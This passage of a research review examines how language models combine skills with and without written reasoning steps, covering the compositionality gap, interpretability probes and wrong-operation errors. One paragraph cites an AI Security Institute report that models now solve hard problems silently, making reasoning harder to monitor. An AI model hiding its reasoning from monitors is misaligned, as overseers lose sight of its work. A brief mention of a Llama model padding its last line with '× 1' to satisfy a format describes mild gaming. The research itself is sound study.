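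Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Zipping the Thought*, separated coarseness from unpredictability by shortening every chain in a regular way. Their problems apply a series of additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23. If a problem starts from 1 and calls for × 3, × 4, × 2 and − 1, the three kinds of chain look like this:

| Kind of chain | What the model writes |
|---|---|
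| Explicit | 1 × 3 = 3, then 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 × 2 = 1, then 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Composed | 1 × 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 × 2 − 1 = 0 |
| Implicit | 3 × 4 = 12, then 1 − 1 = 0 |

Composed chains show every operation but leave out some values. Implicit chains show only the second operation of each pair, so the model has to work out the first without writing it.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on problems of 8, 16 and 24 operations, then tested them on problems of 32 to 104 operations. These models were pretrained, so only the fine-tuning data are known. Coarser chains needed more training examples to reach the same accuracy, but could do very well with enough examples. On problems of 96 operations, for example, Qwen2.5-3B scored 94% with explicit chains, 92% with composed chains and 88% with implicit ones. A Llama model of similar size did best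 with composed chains, scoring 91% against 79% with explicit ones.

Models that had learned to take two operations per line could solve long problems with an even number of operations, but they did little better than guessing on problems with an odd number. An odd problem ends with one operation left over, and the fine-tuning data had no lines with only one.

These models could surely add 2 to a number, but they apparently hadn't learned to write a step with only one operation. This resembles the error in the running example, where a model applies opposition and swap together although only the swap remains. The cause may be different, since here the fine-tuning data had fixed the number of operations in each step. Reinforcement learning on odd-length problems later corrected the error, though one Llama model did this by adding "× 1" to its last line so that the line still had two operations.

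### What the training data must include

Ramesh and colleagues tried training a model on single functions alone, with the identity in at least four of the five positions in each chain. The model saw every function in its usual position and in the step-by-step format, but never saw two functions change the string in the same chain. It didn't learn to combine them, either in the usual order or in new ones, and had particular trouble with combinations of four or five functions. A likely reason is that the model could fit the training data perfectly without learning to make a second change.

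When trained on the single functions plus only ten combinations, the model could handle nearly all the 3,125 combinations in the usual order. But when all the training combinations contained exactly two functions, it did not generalise to most of the others, because it needed combinations of at least three functions.

Models had more trouble with functions in new orders. In these experiments, each function normally appears in only one of the five positions. If any function can go in any position, there are 21⁵, or about 4 million, combinations. A model trained only on the usual order couldn't handle new ones, even though it wrote out its steps. Training on 100 combinations with functions out of their usual positions helped only partly. Accuracy fell as more functions moved and as fewer positions held the identity function.

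Pruthi and colleagues found the same weakness when they changed the order bias gradually, making some functions more common in certain positions during training and less common there in the test. Accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models as the pairs of neighbouring functions in the two sets became more different. A model that writes its steps needs only one copy of each skill, but training that always puts a skill in the same position can make the skill depend on that position.

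A model can also learn to use a fixed number of steps. Yao and colleagues trained a model on chains of one and two hops, and it couldn't answer three-hop questions. But it could answer the same questions when the researchers split each into two overlapping two-hop questions, so it had the facts and could join them. After they added three-hop examples to the training data, accuracy rose above 90%, including on facts the model had seen only individually.

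Models trained on written steps therefore need to see far fewer combinations, but they still need some. These combinations have to be varied: they should include chains of several active skills, and they should show each skill in the positions, and alongside the adjacent skills, where the model will later need it.

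## How well do models combine skills without writing the steps?

Small transformers trained from scratch often fail on new combinations of skills when they answer without writing steps, but they have learned only an artificial task. Large pretrained models, which are trained on far more text, often answer composite questions correctly without them. When a large model gets one wrong, it may have failed to combine two facts, or it may have lacked one of them.

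### The compositionality gap

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) separated these explanations in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects, and also asked for each fact on its own. The compositionality gap is the share of composite questions that a model gets wrong although it answers every component question correctly:

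gap = (both parts right, combination wrong) ÷ (both parts right)

The gap persisted even in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. To narrow it, Press and colleagues wrote a prompt called self-ask, whose solved examples break a question into follow-up questions. Given the question "What is the capital of Hamlet's country?", the model would write "Which country is Hamlet from?", answer "Denmark", then write "What is the capital of Denmark?" and answer "Copenhagen". Self-ask is a form of chain-of-thought in which the model writes each operation before its result.

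For *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) wrote 20 two-hop chains, such as Eiffel Tower → France → Paris, and tested three small open models from 2024 and 2025 on them.

| Model | First fact | Second fact | Combined question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20/20 | 20/20 | 12/20 | 8/20 = 40% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20/20 | 20/20 | 11/20 | 9/20 = 45% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19/20 | 20/20 | 12/20 | 7/19 or 8/19, about 40% |

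Llama missed one of the single facts, so only 19 chains count towards its gap. The exact gap depends on whether it still answered the combined question correctly for the other chain.

These numbers are rough. When Yavuz reworded the combined questions, Qwen got 14 right instead of 12, which lowers its gap to 30%. Also, 8 failures in only 20 chains are compatible with a true failure rate from about 20% to 60%.

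Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap on a larger scale, using 18 tasks with ten solved examples in each prompt. In one task, which resembles opposition followed by another skill, the model takes the opposite of an English word and translates it into Spanish (bogus → authentic → auténtico). A Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters had a gap of 20% to 100%, depending on the task. It did no better at the combination on tasks where it often got both parts right.

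They then compared more models on four of the tasks.

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini, a reasoning model | 49% → 18% |

Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns, and the gap was no smaller for the Llama model with 405 billion parameters than for the one with 70 billion. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so comparing their scores with those of models that answered directly gives some idea of how much written steps can help. The comparison is loose, because GPT-4o and o4-mini probably differ in other ways too.

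Part of the gap that remains when the model can write out its steps may come from the scoring, which gives no credit for another good Spanish word for "authentic".

### Stopping at the bridge

When Yavuz's models made mistakes, they typically answered with the bridge. Asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, for example, a model would answer "Denmark". It seems to apply only one of the two operations needed, although it can perform both. In the running example, by contrast, a model applies a second operation that isn't needed.

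Yavuz also found that changing a few neurons (single values in the feed-forward layers) could cause this error. For each chain that a model had answered correctly, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and recorded their values while the model answered the question about the first fact alone. Yavuz then copied those values into the model as it was about to answer the combined question. After this change, Qwen and Llama each ranked the bridge above the right answer in 10 of 11 chains, and Gemma did so in 8 of 10. Copying 12 random neurons never had this effect. In many chains, copying a few of the selected neurons was enough, and sometimes copying one was.

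The experiment shows that a correct direct answer can be fragile. The bridge is close behind the right answer, and a small disturbance can put it ahead. Values copied from a different chain's combined question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect is plain disruption. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that these neurons control whether the model goes on to the second fact.

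### Is there a middle value at all?

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that when a model answers a two-hop question directly, it sometimes works out the bridge internally and sometimes goes straight from the question to the answer. Like Yao and colleagues, they read each layer through the model's output stage. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite became readable before the Spanish word. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never became readable, even when the year was right.

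In most individual cases, the middle value was either clearly visible or clearly not, and models could answer correctly either way. Its visibility was only weakly related to a task's accuracy (r² = 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation).

The route was more closely related to how the model represents the words. A transformer stores a list of numbers for every token it can read and another for every token it can write. For some tasks, adding the same list to each input's list gives approximately the list for the right answer. The better a task fitted this pattern, the less often a middle value appeared (r² = 0.65, across 12 tasks). Looking up the middle value is presumably less necessary when this shortcut is available.

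However, a model's internal state may contain a value that researchers can't read from it. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested this with a digit that the model only had to copy from the question. In most tests, a standard classifier trained on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt identified the digit at most 27% of the time, where chance is 10%. But by comparing prompts that differed only in that digit, Merin could recover it in roughly 80% to 90% of cases or more. Khandelwal and Pavlick's result is stronger evidence than a single failed reading, because they also tried a second reading method and altered the models' internal states directly.

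Merin found clear evidence that Qwen2.5-7B can work out which country a city is in without writing it, and use that to find the country's capital. The model had to complete a sentence naming the capital of a given city's country. At the position of the city's name, Merin replaced the part of the model's internal state that represented the country with the same part from a city in another country. The answer changed to the other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 cases.

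The country was readable at the last token of the prompt over 90% of the time from layer 12 on, but replacing it there changed nothing. So the model doesn't necessarily use a middle value at the point where it is readable.

### Two small sums

The same model, Qwen2.5-7B, behaved differently on arithmetic. Merin's problems, which follow a design by Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), have two operations on single digits. For example, if b = 5 − 2 and a = 7 − b, what is a? The model reproduced the expected chain exactly in 99.8% of problems when it wrote out the full chain, and got 69% of random problems right when it answered directly.

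On a related set of problems, where the model scored 76% overall, its direct accuracy depended heavily on which operations it had to combine.

| Operations | Correct when answering directly |
|---|---|
| The calculation of b is an addition | 88% |
| The calculation of b is a subtraction | 64% |
| Both calculations are subtractions | 38% |

All these problems have the same number of steps, so the number of operations alone can't explain why a model needs to write the steps down. The low score on double subtraction may come from treating 7 − (5 − 2) as 7 − 5 − 2, which gives 0 instead of 4. Once the model has written b down as 3, it can't make that mistake.

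To test whether the model computed b as an intermediate step, Merin used pairs of problems with the same answer but different values of b and k (the number that b is added to or subtracted from). Merin replaced the model's whole internal state at the five tokens between b's equation and the token just before the answer. If the model had worked out b and carried it through those tokens, its answer should have changed in a predictable way. This happened in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the state at one of the original digits.

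The model apparently used the digits again and combined them in roughly the last fifth of its 28 layers. It might have memorised the results for common sets of three digits. When the paired problems had different answers, the replacement produced the other problem's answer about 8% of the time, so there may still have been a weak early trace of the answer, or of b together with k.

Kudo and colleagues argued that when models write a chain, they compute the intermediate results only as they write them. Merin's tests neither confirmed nor ruled out that the model computes a result earlier. They did show that when the model writes a shortened chain, it calculates b from the digits rather than from a finished value it already holds, so the chain contributes to the calculation. Replacing only the part of the internal state that holds the copied digit changed the written b in 96% of pairs, while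 replacing the part that seemed to represent b itself changed it in 2%.

This also makes it less clear that a model that answers directly is doing the same steps silently. It may turn "* Rich Humble #" into "Proud Poor" without ever representing "Poor Proud" as a separate result.

### Why having both facts isn't enough

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, 2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts to find out why a model combines some pairs of facts but not others. The training data included every fact individually, but only some of them in two-hop questions.

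| First fact appeared in two-hop training | Second fact appeared in two-hop training | New questions, answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Succeeds |
| No | Yes | Succeeds, after longer training |
| Yes | No | Stays near chance |
| No | No | Stays near chance |

The model could use a fact it hadn't seen in two-hop questions to find the bridge, but not to get from the bridge to the answer. Zhang and colleagues traced this to different layers handling the two steps. The model had worked out the bridge by layer 5. With enough training, it represented the same bridge in much the same way whichever fact had led to it, so the upper layers could find the answer even if the first fact was new to two-hop questions.

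The problem is that training on single facts doesn't teach the upper layers to look facts up. Suppose the model learns that the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen. Its lower layers look up "Copenhagen", and the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. In a two-hop question, however, "Denmark" first appears in the middle of the network, so the upper layers have to look up the capital.

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training the upper layers further on the missing facts, presented as internal representations instead of words. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially. They also trained a model whose top four layers shared parameters with its bottom four, so that it ran through the same layers twice. This model learned to answer all four kinds of question. Written steps have a similar effect without changing the architecture, because after the model writes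 "Denmark", its next pass starts again at the bottom layers, where the fact is stored.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found an even larger failure in ordinary language. They trained models of GPT-2's size on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as each person's birthday, university, friend and enemy. The models correctly answered 97% of questions about a single fact but only about 1% of questions that combined facts, such as when someone's friend was born. Models with 124 million to 774 million parameters did equally badly.

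The researchers then added two-hop text about some of the people to the pretraining data, in nine different mixtures. The best mixture raised accuracy on two-hop questions to 76% for people who appeared in that text. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% in every mixture.

The wording of the added text also affected accuracy. Text that named the bridge left accuracy at 2% when added alone, while ordinary sentences that omitted the bridge raised it to 54%. Text that named the bridge helped only when combined with text that didn't. So seeing worked steps in pretraining doesn't necessarily teach a model to skip them. Even the best models scored about 1% on questions that joined three facts.

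Karmim and colleagues found complete failure on new people, whereas Zhang and colleagues found partial success. These results are compatible because everyone whom Karmim and colleagues kept out of the two-hop text had friends and enemies from that same group. Both facts in each question were therefore unfamiliar in combination, and Zhang and colleagues' model also failed in that case (last row of the table above).

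A model can combine facts about an entity even if its training included no two-hop text about that entity. The model in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* did so once its training also included the single facts in the second-hop position, with a meaningless placeholder filling the rest of the question. Karmim and colleagues' conclusion that such two-hop text is necessary is therefore too strong as a general rule.

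The same study removed parts of this recipe one at a time. When only the held-out facts appeared in the new format, the model failed on them. Without any two-hop examples, it failed even to combine familiar facts. The model seems to need some two-hop examples to learn to combine facts, and a shared format to apply what it learned to the remaining facts. The study used a small artificial world of 200 entities, and the placeholder has no obvious equivalent in ordinary text.

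### Which tasks still need written steps?

The small models in these studies are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do without writing the steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, published its latest results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without written working. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier had solved only problems estimated to take about 6 minutes.

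OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without written steps to better pretraining. Models reason better this way when their base version, before further training, has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some architecture changes also help. Khandelwal and Pavlick's larger Llama models had stopped improving on two-hop tasks, but increasing size is only one way to improve text prediction.

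A model at this level surely doesn't need to write out 7 − (5 − 2), and many harder problems no longer require written steps either. But we can't infer from a student's 40 minutes how many operations must be done in sequence, because some competition problems have short solutions that are hard to find. If the theorists' conjecture about fixed depth holds, models still need to write out long calculations in which every step depends on the previous result.

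Whether a model needs written steps to combine facts probably depends on the facts. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that appear together in long natural texts can replace deliberate two-hop training. If they can, a large model should be able to get from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris without writing the intermediate step, but have more trouble with obscure facts it has seen only in separate documents. The mathematics scores don't settle this, because a calculation doesn't usually depend on joining two rarely connected facts. For obscure facts, it is safer to have the model write the intermediate fact.

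Karmim and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that failed to combine memorised facts could combine facts given in the prompt. The running example is harder because the model must also infer what * and # mean. The open models that Xu and colleagues tested did badly on such tasks when they saw only the separate skills. An obvious way to help them is to have them write the middle line, although written steps make the answers worse on some tasks.

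## How can an intermediate step trigger the wrong operation?

Liu and colleagues tested whether writing out an intermediate step helps when a model has to learn two skills, and how to combine them, from the prompt alone. The intermediate step helped some models and hurt others. In at least some of the failures, the model wrote a correct intermediate step and then applied the wrong operation to it.

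### Twelve models and nine word tasks

The twelve open models were four original Llama models (7 to 65 billion parameters), three Llama 2 models, two Mistral models, Llama 3.3 (70 billion), and two DeepSeek distillations (8 and 70 billion). Each of the nine composite tasks combined two simple skills, such as opposition, swap, capitalisation, putting a verb in the past tense, or adding one to a number.

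Every prompt contained k examples of each single skill, with k ranging from 2 to 30, and between 0 and 10 composite examples, followed by a composite query. The researchers shuffled the examples because order had a large effect. On opposition and swap, for example, the accuracy of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B changed drastically depending on whether the composite examples came first, in the middle or last. Each model answered up to 100 queries per task under each of four random seeds.

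In slides for a May 2025 talk, Liu and colleagues also reported that the models scored close to zero on the single skills without examples, so the models didn't know what * and # meant. They reported that with examples, the models solved the single skills easily, but this seems overstated for opposition, given the low scores in Xu and colleagues' tests.

### More examples of a skill, fewer correct answers

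More composite examples raised accuracy on composite queries, but more examples of the single skills lowered it. Llama 13B's accuracy on composite queries fell by an average of 7.5 points when the number of examples of each skill rose from 2 to 30.

Most models showed the same trend, though not on every task. When the prompt had many composite examples, the largest Llama 2 and Mistral models did well on the easier tasks no matter how many single-skill examples it contained, but they still lost a lot of accuracy on opposition and swap. The smaller DeepSeek distillation seemed almost unaffected, mainly because its accuracy had levelled off on the easier tasks. Extra single-skill examples could still lower its accuracy on other tasks.

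More composite examples also made the models worse at queries that called for only one skill. So the models have trouble telling apart the kinds of example in a mixed prompt, whether the query is simple or composite.

### Matching the query to the wrong example

To see what the models were doing instead, Liu and colleagues compared the wrong answers with the results of applying only one skill. For "* Rich Humble #", the possible answers are:

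| What the model applies | Answer |
|---|---|
| Opposition only | Poor Proud |
| Swap only | Humble Rich |
| Opposition and swap | Proud Poor |

Many of the errors were answers of the first two kinds. The researchers kept 10 swap examples and 5 composite examples in the prompt and increased the number of opposition examples. In all three models they show, opposition-only answers became more common, while swap-only answers and correct answers became rarer. When they added composite examples instead, correct answers became more common.

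They propose that a model matches the query to an example in the prompt and does what that example shows. They suggest that the chance of matching a given task is proportional to the number of examples of that task.

The number of examples affects how a model treats the query, but not in strict proportion. In one of the main comparisons, the prompt had 30 examples of each single skill and only 2 composite examples. A model that followed those proportions would treat the query as composite 2 times in 62, or about 3% of the time. The twelve models actually answered between 33% and 81% of these queries correctly, averaged over the nine tasks. They must strongly favour the composite examples, presumably because only those share both symbols with the query.

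An earlier experiment in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) supports this. Researchers gave models prompts with 20 examples of each of several tasks. The models typically gave substantial probability to the answers for at least two tasks at once, so a model can have several candidate operations for one query. But they didn't divide the probability equally, and in one set of tasks they gave almost none to two of the possible answers.

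Liu and colleagues next asked what a model uses to match a query to an example. They replaced either the symbols or the words in the composite examples with those from an unrelated capitalisation task.

| Version | Composite example | Query | Expected answer | Effect of more single-skill examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | * Eager Proud # → Humble Listless | * Rich Humble # | Proud Poor | Lower accuracy |
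| New symbols | ( Eager Proud ) → Humble Listless | ( Rich Humble ) | Proud Poor | Little effect |
| New words | * Accept Low # → ACCEPT LOW | * Rich Humble # | RICH HUMBLE | Accuracy still changes |

Single-skill examples do harm when they share a symbol with the query. When they used new symbols, they did little harm, even though the prompt was just as long. This counts against the idea that the examples hurt merely by distracting the model or making the prompt longer.

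The version with new words is harder to interpret. It defines "* … #" as capitalisation, which contradicts what the single-skill examples show about * and #. A model that combined the two skills perfectly would answer "Proud Poor" and be marked wrong. If accuracy falls as single-skill examples are added, the model may be following one of the wrong examples, or it may be combining the skills as those examples suggest. Both involve matching by symbol, but only the first is the failure that Liu and colleagues describe.

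Another experiment compared the outputs of Mistral 7B's attention layers for 100 single-skill queries and 100 composite queries, all given after the same examples. For opposition and swap, which the models did poorly on, the outputs for a single-skill query and a composite query were about as similar as those for two queries of the same kind. For opposition and past tense, which the models did well on, the outputs for the two kinds of query were clearly different.

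This fits the idea that a model fails when it doesn't detect that a query is composite. But the evidence comes from two tasks that differ in other ways as well, and the researchers didn't alter the attention to see whether the answers would change. They also found that the query's tokens attended somewhat more to composite examples than to single-skill ones, though the amounts were of the same order of magnitude. This is another sign that the models partly distinguish the two kinds of example.

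### A correct line followed by the wrong operation

For the chain-of-thought test, Liu and colleagues added the middle line to every composite example and left the single-skill examples as they were. The models usually copied the format and wrote two steps. But adding single-skill examples still lowered their accuracy, and the researchers give one case in full:

| | Query | Middle line | Final answer |
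|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | * Grow Respect # | Shrink Disrespect # | Disrespect Shrink |
| Model | * Grow Respect # | Shrink Disrespect # | Respect Grow |

The first step is correct. The model replaced both words with their opposites, kept them in order, dropped the * and kept the #, so only the swap remained. But according to Liu and colleagues, the model then applied both opposition and the swap. Opposition turned "Shrink Disrespect" back into "Grow Respect", and the swap made it "Respect Grow".

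Because the two oppositions cancel out, a test of direct answering would count this as a swap-only error. But the middle line shows that the model did find the opposites, so it can't simply have overlooked the *.

The middle line doesn't settle what happened next, though. The model can produce its final answer from either of two earlier lines, with either of two operations:

| Line the model works from | Swap only | Opposition and swap |
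|---|---|---|
| Original words: Grow Respect | Respect Grow (wrong) | Disrespect Shrink (correct) |
| Middle line: Shrink Disrespect | Disrespect Shrink (correct) | Respect Grow (wrong) |

So the wrong answer could come from the selection error that Liu and colleagues describe or from a carrying error. A correct answer is just as ambiguous, because the model could have applied both operations to the original words without using its middle line.

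One of the other eight tasks could distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the task is to add one to numbers and then capitalise words, and the query contains "684 cat". The middle line should contain "685 cat" and the answer should be "685 CAT". A model that repeats both operations on the middle line would write "686 CAT", while one that goes back to the original input would write "684 CAT". Liu and colleagues don't report how often either answer occurred.

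### Why the model might do too much

Liu and colleagues attribute the error in the chain, like the errors in direct answers, to the model matching its current step to the wrong examples. After writing "Shrink Disrespect #", the model should follow the swap examples, such as "Sad Less #" becoming "Less Sad", or the second half of the chains in the prompt. If it applies both operations, it is treating the middle line like the opening line of a composite example.

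In every chain in the prompt, the last line is related to the line before it by a swap, and to the first line by opposition and swap. A model learning from a few chains has to work out which relation to use and which line to apply it to. If it learns the relation between the first and last lines but applies it to the middle one, it makes this error. The * could also contribute. It is absent from the middle line but still appears in the query a few tokens earlier, and the symbol experiments suggest that shared symbols strongly affect which examples a model follows.

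This explanation is still a conjecture. The attention measurements come from prompts without written steps, so they don't show which examples the model was using when it wrote "Respect Grow". The researchers also didn't hide the original query after the first step, which would have shown whether the leftover * caused the error. And the matching idea is very flexible, because the prompt contains examples that can explain both direct answers in which the model applies too few skills and a chain in which it applies too many. A real test would require stating in advance which examples a model will follow at which step.

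### How common is the error?

Liu and colleagues describe the wrong-operation error and give the one example above, but they don't report how often it occurs. We can only set an upper limit, which is the share of answers that were wrong for any reason. The table shows average accuracy over the nine tasks with 30 examples of each single skill and 2 composite examples.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Change |
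|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 32.6% | 42.2% | +9.6 |
| Llama 13B | 56.2% | 51.2% | −5.0 |
| Llama 30B | 67.6% | 72.7% | +5.1 |
| Llama 65B | 63.4% | 64.0% | +0.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.6% | 45.9% | −3.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 68.7% | 65.7% | −3.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8% | 77.6% | −3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.1% | 64.9% | −1.2 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2% | 77.6% | +6.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 92.2% | +15.0 |
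| DeepSeek distillation 8B | 58.2% | 60.7% | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek distillation 70B | 71.3% | 85.9% | +14.6 |

Chain-of-thought raised accuracy in seven models and lowered it in five. With roughly 3,400 answers behind each score, the changes for Llama 65B and Mistral 7B are small enough to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues' heading for this experiment, that chain-of-thought examples "may not help", is accurate but understates the gains in the two best models. Chain-of-thought removed about two-thirds of Llama 3.3's errors and half of the larger DeepSeek distillation's.

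The newer models account for most of the benefit. The slides from May 2025 cover only the nine Llama, Llama 2 and Mistral models, which improved by 0.6 points on average. The three models the researchers added later all improved, by 10.7 points on average. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Llama 2 70B got worse. Newer models have probably seen many more worked solutions in training, and the DeepSeek distillations learned specifically from long written reasoning.

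With chain-of-thought, Llama 3.3 gave a wrong answer 7.8% of the time. So it used the wrong operation at the second step in at most 7.8% of its answers, unless the wrong operation sometimes leads to the right answer.

If a model repeats the first skill at the second step, its answer should still be correct on the five tasks that begin with capitalisation or past tense, because capitalising a word twice has the same result as capitalising it once, and putting "paid" in the past tense again changes nothing. The error would show up only on the four tasks that begin with opposition, swap or adding one. An average over all nine tasks could therefore hide many wrong operations. To count them, one would have to read the second steps on tasks where repeating the first skill changes the answer.

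None of these models is close to the best of 2026. Liu and colleagues' slides list Qwen3 and Llama 4 as models to try next, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on those or any newer model. Llama 3.3 did well with only two chains in the prompt, so a current model would probably make few mistakes on these nine tasks. Harder tasks, with more skills or less familiar ones, might still cause the same fault.

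### What a learner that mixes up its examples can't do

Liu and colleagues also proved that a certain kind of confusion must lead to errors. Their Proposition 2 concerns any learner that receives one set of examples for each skill and one for the composite task. It makes two assumptions about the learner:

- It doesn't distinguish between the sets. If we exchange their labels, so that the opposition examples carry the label "composite" and the other way round, the learner behaves the same.
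- It is "focusing", which means that its expected error on the task we ask for is no higher than its error on any other task in the prompt.

Suppose the two single skills give different answers on at least a share Δ of inputs. Then there are cases in which the learner's error on the composite task is at least

Δ / 3.

In the running example, opposition turns "Rich Humble" into "Poor Proud", swap turns it into "Humble Rich", and their composite turns it into "Proud Poor". Because the labels make no difference, the learner gives the same answers whichever task we ask for. Each answer can be right for at most one of the three tasks, so the learner's accuracies on them can't add up to more than 100%. It must also do at least as well on the task we ask for as on the others, which means it has to be equally accurate on all three. Its accuracy on the composite task is therefore at most a third.

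The general limit is weaker because it assumes only that the two single skills differ from each other. Wherever they differ, an answer must be wrong for at least one of them, so the errors on the two skills add up to at least Δ, and the average over three tasks is at least Δ/3. The composite task can't do better than the average. (For tasks with T steps, the published limit is Δ(T − 1)/(T + 1). The proof seems to count each error twice, which makes this too high for three or more steps, but the error still can't fall below a third of Δ.)

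Eleven of the twelve real models don't fit the proof's assumptions. When answering directly, they each scored above 49%, well above a third, even with 60 single-skill examples and only 2 composite ones in the prompt. In the proof, the inputs for all the tasks look alike, but in the actual prompts the symbols distinguish "* Rich Humble #" from "* Rich Humble", which gives the models an advantage.

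The proposition is also about whole tasks rather than individual steps. It shows what happens when a learner treats examples of one skill as examples of the combination, but it doesn't prove that a model that has written a correct intermediate step will choose the wrong operation next. Liu and colleagues say only that they made similar observations for chain-of-thought. They also prove that, by contrast, a learner that knows which step each example belongs to can identify every skill from enough examples, and they used this result to design a labelled form of chain-of-thought.

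### The wrong operation in other tasks

Computer code provides stronger evidence that a model can select the wrong operation and still execute it correctly. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, studied a transformer trained on records of running Python programs. To predict what a program does, the transformer writes the next line of the program, then the values of all the variables, and repeats. Selection and execution therefore appear as separate pieces of text.

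In a simplified example, a = 6, b = 8 and c = 6, and the program's next line is "a, b, c = b, a, c", so the new values should be 8, 6 and 6. The model instead wrote "a, b, c = c, a, b", which isn't in the program, and gave 6, 6 and 8, the correct values for the line it wrote.

Rahmani tested this on programs that rearrange five variables 8 to 128 times. The model's accuracy fell as the programs got longer and collapsed beyond 64 steps. Most failures began with a wrong line like the one above. When Rahmani supplied the right line at every step, so that the model only had to work out the values, the model got 90% of the 128-step programs right. If its remaining errors were independent, it made about one error every 1,200 steps.

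This experiment fixes the selection of operations, leaves execution to the model, and measures the difference, which the study of word tasks did not do. But here the model only has to copy the next line to select an operation, because it learned the format in training and the program lists every operation in order. In the running example, the model has to infer from examples which operation comes next. Li and colleagues' classification of errors in long chains includes the kind of fault Rahmani found, under the name "operation recall errors", and separates it from errors of calculation. For example, a step may subtract 31 although the question says to add 48.

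Models can also choose the right function but misapply it, even in Rahmani's work. Most of the errors Rahmani's model made on short programs that chain together functions on strings of characters were of this kind. Its accuracy on these programs fell from 75% with two functions to 25% with five, although it averaged about 95% on the same functions one at a time. Rahmani blames the way the model splits text into tokens, because a small change to a string can change all the tokens around it.

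A newer case looks more like the error with opposition. *RuleTrek* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can find and apply rules over many steps, includes a game with a protective ward that works only once. Qwen3.8-Flash found the right rule but kept treating the ward as active after it had been used up. In the same scenario, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol kept track of the change and finished in 34 steps. Qwen's mistake is much like applying the * again after the opposites have already been written. But this is a single game, and the mistake could equally be a failure to keep track of the state.

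Models can also select too few operations. *RuleArena* (2024), an earlier benchmark of real-world rules, found that models of that year often left out some of the rules they needed. They seldom chose rules that didn't apply, at least in areas where the rules were clearly distinct, and they usually applied a chosen rule correctly. Their omissions are closer to the direct answers in Liu and colleagues' study, where a model performs only opposition or only the swap.

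### Swapping a new operation for a familiar one

A model that has just learned an operation from the prompt might fall back on a better-known one. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) tested this in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* by defining logical operators under invented names and asking models to evaluate expressions such as (A DREM B) DREM C, where DREM is true when its two inputs are equal. Claude Sonnet 4 got 14 of 50 such expressions wrong, and all 14 wrong answers matched the result of using AND instead. All 6 of Llama 3.1 70B's errors matched OR.

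The evidence that the models substitute specific familiar operators is weaker than Rao and colleagues suggest. They calculate odds of less than one in a million for Claude's pattern, in which all 14 errors match AND. With two DREMs, the expression is true when one or all three of the inputs are true, while the version with AND is true only when all three are. Each error must therefore be an answer of "False" for an expression with exactly one true input. If Claude merely said "False" too often, each wrong "False" would have a three in four chance of matching AND, and all 14 would match about 2% of the time. Some substitution is still the likelier explanation for Claude, but by the same reasoning, a simple lean towards "True" would produce Llama's pattern about 18% of the time.

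It is also unclear how many of these errors occurred in a chain of thought rather than in direct answers, because the standard prompt asked for only "True" or "False" and GPT-4o usually answered in a few tokens at this length. The researchers report response lengths in detail only for GPT-4o.

On longer expressions, with seven operators, Claude did write out its steps but made a different error. In 31 cases it worked through every step correctly, reached "True" at the last one, and then answered "False". When the researchers showed it these chains in a new conversation and asked for the value at the last step, it gave the right value every time. The model had failed to copy a result it had already written, and no wrong operation was involved. A correct chain with a wrong final answer is therefore not enough to diagnose a wrong operation, unless a particular other operation would have produced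 that answer.

### When selection isn't the problem

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) reports the opposite of Liu and colleagues' finding. It covers tasks in which a model has to follow the rules of an abstract machine. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, graded the failed attempts. It gave high scores for understanding the terms of the task but lower scores for applying the rules for moving from state to state, which averaged between 3 and 4 out of 5. The study concludes that models understand the rules but fail to carry them out, often because they lose track of the current state.

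This result conflicts with the others less than it seems to. In such a machine, the current state determines which rule applies next. A model that loses track of the state will select the wrong rule and may then apply it perfectly. The grading counts this as a failure to apply the rules, but it is just as much a failure to select the right one.

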